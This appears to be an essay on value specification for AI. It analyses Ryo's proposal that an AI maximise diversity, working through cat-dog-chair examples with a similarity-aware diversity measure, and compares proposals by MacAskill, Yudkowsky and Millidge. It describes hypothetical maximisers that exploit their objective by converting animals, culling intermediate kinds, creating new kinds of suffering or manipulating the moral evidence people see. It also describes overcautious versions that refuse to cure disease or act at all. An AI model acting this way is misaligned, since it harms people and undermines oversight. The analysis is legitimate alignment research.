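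Ryo wrote *Open-ended/Phenomenal Ethics (TLDR)* in reply to Cannell's proposal that an AI maximise people's power. One worry was that such an AI would turn each person into whichever version of themselves plans furthest ahead. Ryo hopes to avoid this by widening the AI's concern from people to every physical event, alive or not, so that it gives as many things as possible more room to act and develop.

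A commenter on the first post suggests empowering every agent in the world, in proportion to the evidence that it is an agent. Ryo replies that any model of what people want will be incomplete, and that an AI optimising such a model might change people until they fitted it. An AI that maximises diversity doesn't need to know anyone's preferences, which makes it look safer, but it does need a model of how different things are from each other. An optimiser can exploit the faults in that model too.

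### Cats, dogs and chairs

Ryo treats states as points in a space where a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. Another blue dog therefore adds little diversity to a world that already has blue dogs. Ryo also counts how many different kinds of change a thing can cause elsewhere.

The posts give no formula, but a measure from ecology fits the first part of this description well. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised a family of diversity measures that allow for how alike the kinds are, as *Metric-like spaces as enriched categories* (2025) explains. At order 2, the measure is

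D = 1 / (sum over all i and j of pᵢ · pⱼ · Zᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the share of kind i, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of kinds i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The sum is the average similarity of two things picked at random, so diversity is high when this average is low.

Suppose a world contains equal numbers of cats, dogs and chairs. Cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.8, and chairs have a similarity of 0 to both. Of the nine equally likely pairings, three match a kind with itself, two match a cat with a dog, and four match an animal with a chair. The average similarity is therefore 4.6/9, or 0.51, and the diversity is its reciprocal, 1.96. A measure that ignored similarity would give 3.

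*Quality-diversity in dissimilarity spaces* (2022) finds the maximum with linear algebra. It gives each kind a weight, chosen so that, for every kind, the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by the similarity to that kind, is 1. The weight is 1 for chairs and 0.556 each for cats and dogs, because 0.556 + 0.8 × 0.556 = 1. When all the weights are positive, as here, their total is the maximum diversity, 2.11, and each kind's best share is its weight divided by that total: 26 per cent cats, 26 per cent dogs and 47 per cent chairs.

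If the world holds 300 of each, a maximiser with no other material will turn about 126 animals into chairs. With plenty of spare wood, it could reach the same mixture by building 240 more chairs and leaving the animals alone. It would choose whichever was easier, because the score has no term for what happens to an animal.

Choosing a different order wouldn't help, because Leinster and Meckes proved in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) that a single mixture maximises diversity at every order. They also found that this mixture can leave out some species entirely. A kind that lies between two others is at risk even if nothing else is quite like it. Suppose mules are 0.8 like horses and 0.8 like donkeys, while horses and donkeys are 0.5 alike. Equal parts of all three have a diversity of 1.25, but half horses and half donkeys have 1.33, so the maximiser would get rid of the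 mules.

*The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) shows that maximum diversity never falls when someone adds a kind or when kinds become less alike. Each new kind that is unlike everything else raises the maximum by 1. Adding one such kind to the example raises the maximum to 3.11, and the share of animals that maximises diversity falls from 53 to 36 per cent. With a thousand such kinds, that share falls to about a tenth of one per cent. The AI could also breed cats until their similarity to dogs was only 0.4, which would raise the original maximum from 2.11 to 2.43.

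### Counting the past and the future

Ryo's answer to such conversions is that a good measure of diversity includes states far in the future. Cats may evolve into many new animals over the next ten million years, but chairs won't, so turning cats into chairs would lose those later states. Ryo argues that the universe can't keep producing new states without ecosystems, so the AI would have to look after them. Ryo also appeals to computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes have no shortcut, to argue that an AI that hurried an ecosystem along would miss whatever only a slow history can produce.

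This is a good reason to keep living things, but it protects lineages better than individuals. An AI could preserve the cats' future by keeping a few thousand breeding animals. A process without a shortcut can still run faster on faster hardware, so if simulated forests counted as states of the universe, the AI might run evolution on computers and use the real forests for something else.

Counting all of history may even weaken the protection. If the score pools every moment, the kinds don't have to exist at the same time. A world with only cats for 26 centuries, only dogs for 26 and only chairs for 47 has the same diversity, 2.11, as one that keeps the best mixture throughout.

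### Five parameters against frantic change

Ryo sees the danger that a maximiser would go in for "frantic transformation of everything" in search of new possibilities, and adds five parameters to restrain it:

1. Existing things take priority over potential ones.
2. The more uncertain the AI is, the less impact its actions should have.
3. Things the AI hasn't influenced take priority over things it has.
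4. Normal rates of change take priority over abnormal ones.
5. Conscious beings receive more care.

These are sensible aims, but each can be too weak or too strong. The figures below are invented to show how.

If an existing kind counts ten times as much as a potential one, the AI will destroy an existing kind whenever it can make more than ten new ones from the same material. If the factor is a billion, the AI will refuse to wipe out a disease, because the disease is also an existing kind. Anything the AI builds also gets this priority once it exists.

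How much a penalty on uncertainty restrains the AI depends on the AI's own estimate of how uncertain it is. If the penalty is weak or the AI is overconfident, it goes ahead with a disastrous plan. If the penalty is very strong, the AI can do nothing, because it is never completely certain of anything. The penalty would also give the AI a reason to make the world easier to predict, for example by replacing a forest with a warehouse of chairs.

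The priority given to things the AI hasn't influenced is hard to maintain because the AI's influence spreads. If a forest counts ten times as much before the AI affects it as afterwards, pollution from one of the AI's factories removes nine-tenths of the forest's protection, and the AI may then find the forest worth clearing. A person who takes a medicine that the AI designed loses protection in the same way. But if the priority is too strong, the AI can't offer anyone the medicine.

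Ryo defines a normal rate as the rate at which something changes without intervention, leaving aside catastrophes such as mass extinctions. A loose limit on the speed of change lets the AI remake the world quickly. Even a limit of 1 per cent a year would leave less than 1 per cent of the original world after 500 years. Strict limits also slow down good changes. If a disease kills 1,000 people a year and the AI must let it fade evenly over 50 years, about 25,000 people will die whom an immediate cure could have saved.

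The parameter for conscious beings could be a bonus, w times the share of things that are animals, which the AI adds to its diversity score. In the world of cats, dogs and chairs, a w of about 2 keeps the three in equal parts. Suppose the AI can also make 999 other kinds of thing, all unlike each other and everything else. If w is below about 1,000, the AI leaves fewer than two animals in every thousand things, and if w is above that, it turns everything into cats and dogs. No value of w preserves the original mixture.

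Ryo describes the parameters as variables, not absolutes, so enough potential diversity can outweigh all five, as it can outweigh any fixed weight. Suppose that each parameter makes a new kind count for a tenth as much, so that together they reduce its value by a factor of 100,000. Suppose also that the AI builds things that vary in a number of yes-or-no features, and that each difference between two things halves their similarity. Each extra feature then raises the maximum diversity by a third, and 41 features take it past 100,000.

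With the parameters set extremely high, the AI would leave the world as it is, including its epidemics and wars. If human industry were driving species to extinction, the AI would let diversity fall, even though it was built to increase it.

An absolute rule, such as never killing a conscious being, would apply no matter how much diversity the AI could create by breaking it. Ryo does rank the AI's aims, but puts open-ended diversity first and the empowerment of others fourth, and the more fundamental aim takes priority when they conflict. Findings about human happiness and morality come only after these. To protect people, a designer would have to reverse that order.

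### Whether suffering adds to diversity

A measure of diversity doesn't distinguish pleasant states from unpleasant ones, so an AI that has already produced every pleasant experience it can think of could still raise its score by producing a new kind of agony.

Ryo regards torture as plainly bad, and replies that the proposal produces well-being without anyone having to define it. A being in torment can do little of what it wants and little for anyone else, so its suffering reduces the possibilities that the AI is supposed to increase. Ryo adds that happiness is an unreliable guide, since an addict's pleasure does harm and the discomfort of training does good.

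This reply works only for suffering that disables people. Someone with a constant headache may still write books and raise children, so the AI would gain little by curing the headache. Extra care for conscious beings doesn't solve the problem either. Ryo describes it as taking more precaution, time and energy over them, and an AI could devote all three to producing a rare form of despair.

Ryo also asks readers to compare two futures in which humanity dies out tomorrow. In one, an AI turns the universe into dead matter, and in the other, the universe fills with varied ecosystems and conscious beings. Ryo thinks the second is clearly better, and most people would probably agree, but only if they assumed that those beings' lives were worth living. The claim that diversity is the least harmful goal for a maximiser depends on the same assumption, because a universe of paperclips would contain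 no pain.

### Variety with a ceiling

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, presents a theory that values variety without counting new kinds of torment as a gain. He objects that most theories of what makes a population's future good would favour endless copies of the most efficient happy life. He thinks a world of varied, excellent lives would be better.

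MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby, and better experiences give more light, but further experiences of a similar kind add less and less. He counts suffering separately in the same way and subtracts it. In a simplified version with nine cells, a cell with total welfare x has a brightness of x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. Copies of one experience can light at most six cells, so their value stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

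Unlike diversity in Ryo's proposal, variety in this theory has a maximum value, and a new kind of suffering always makes the world worse. MacAskill is inclined to think that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats the worst of them, though he finds this intuition less clear than the one about good lives.

The ceiling gives implausible results in very bad worlds. In a single cell of the simplified version, the first unit of suffering lowers the total by 0.5, but the hundredth lowers it by only about 0.0001, so adding it along with a faint pleasure worth 0.001 would count as an improvement. MacAskill considers such cases the strongest argument against his view. If every unit of suffering counted equally instead, a tiny chance of vast suffering could outweigh a near-certain paradise.

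*The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that variety between lives benefits nobody. In its example, two people sit in sealed rooms and will never hear of each other. In one world, the first person has a massage and the second has a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. If the massage and the meal are equally good, neither person has any reason to prefer one world, yet the theory ranks the world with the massage higher. One reply is that adding up welfare also requires a viewpoint that nobody occupies. The author finds this puzzling but answers that a sum of welfare at least counts only things that someone feels.

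The same post warns that valuing variety could widen the range of experience and so bring more severe suffering. MacAskill's theory subtracts that suffering, but a simple measure of diversity would reward it.

### Novelty as one value among many

Yudkowsky also thinks a future without novelty would be a disaster, but he doesn't propose maximising novelty. He argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009) that sympathy, boredom and consciousness are the most important human qualities, and that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. He returned to this theme eleven days later in *Value is Fragile*.

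He uses "boredom" to mean the wish for a steady supply of things people can still learn from. A video game doesn't become new because its pixels change shade. People also shouldn't get bored with breathing, which makes everything else possible, or with thinking and caring about other minds, which leave room for endless variety. Novelty belongs somewhere between trivial details like pixel shades and these basic activities. A diversity maximiser makes no exception for the basic activities, so it would value a mind that had stopped learning from evidence, or stopped caring about anyone, as a new kind of mind.

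Yudkowsky imagines aliens with other versions of boredom. Some find enough novelty in new pixel shades and spend eternity doing what people would call the same thing. Others get bored so easily that they never play a game long enough to become good at it.

He doesn't expect an AI to develop human boredom by itself. A paperclip maximiser would look for better methods only while the expected gains justified the resources used in searching, then repeat the best one forever. If he is right, a designer who wants an AI to value novelty for its own sake has to make novelty part of its goal.

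It is less clear how much novelty to include, because people want different amounts. A commenter on the essay points out that some people can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times, while others always need the latest Final Fantasy. A single weight on novelty would not suit both groups.

If losing one value ruins the rest, a simple weighted sum can't represent human values, because enough novelty would make up for having no sympathy. Multiplying the values, as DARLING does with quality and diversity, would prevent this, but a maximiser could still trade nearly all the sympathy for more novelty. Yudkowsky gives no formula and calls any short list of human values a fool's errand, so his essay identifies what a diversity maximiser would miss but doesn't offer a replacement goal.

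### Many value systems inside fixed protections

In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed what he calls maximum entropy morality, which is meant to preserve diversity among moral views. An AI following it would keep many moral theories under consideration because nobody knows which is right. It would use entropy only to avoid claiming more certainty than the evidence supports, and Millidge stresses that entropy is not good in itself.

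For example, suppose an AI gives three theories equal probability, and new evidence shows one of them should have a probability of at least a half. The AI gives that theory exactly a half and the others a quarter each, which is the most even split the evidence allows. The entropy of the distribution falls from 1.58 bits to 1.5. A diversity maximiser would resist the fall or invent more theories to make up for it, but this AI gains nothing by doing so.

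Millidge adds protections to this process. The AI must avoid irreversible changes, keep records that let people undo its decisions, and allow ways of life it disapproves of. No single judge may decide everything. Millidge also sets a welfare floor for people and other beings who now have moral standing. The AI may not kill or torture them, and must make sure they have enough to live on.

The AI's job is to keep the world within these limits. When the world is well inside them, the AI need not act, whereas a maximiser always has another way to raise its score. If animals have moral standing, the floor would protect every cat and dog in the earlier example, however many new kinds the AI could make from them. Some of Millidge's other protections set a very high threshold instead of an absolute ban, so a large enough gain might still override them.

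The AI also needs a way to tell how alike two moral theories are. Otherwise someone could enter 98 nearly identical versions of one theory alongside two others, and equal weights would give that theory 98 per cent of the total. Millidge would give similar theories less weight, which requires the same kind of judgment as comparing cats with dogs. He would also give less weight to fanatical theories that stake everything on a single action. Vetoes could protect minority theories, but too many would leave the AI unable to act, so he suggests a limited number.

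A powerful AI might also choose which moral evidence people see and so lead them to the conclusions it prefers. Millidge would forbid manipulation and have independent parties check the evidence, but he admits there is no clear line between helpful and harmful persuasion.

Millidge recognises that his limits can also be too tight or too loose. An AI that hardly ever revises its moral views preserves today's mistakes, but if it revises them too readily, they may drift until they contain nothing that people now value. Detailed protections are harder to adapt to new circumstances, while vague ones make drift easier. He hopes to fix only the most important protections and let the rest change.
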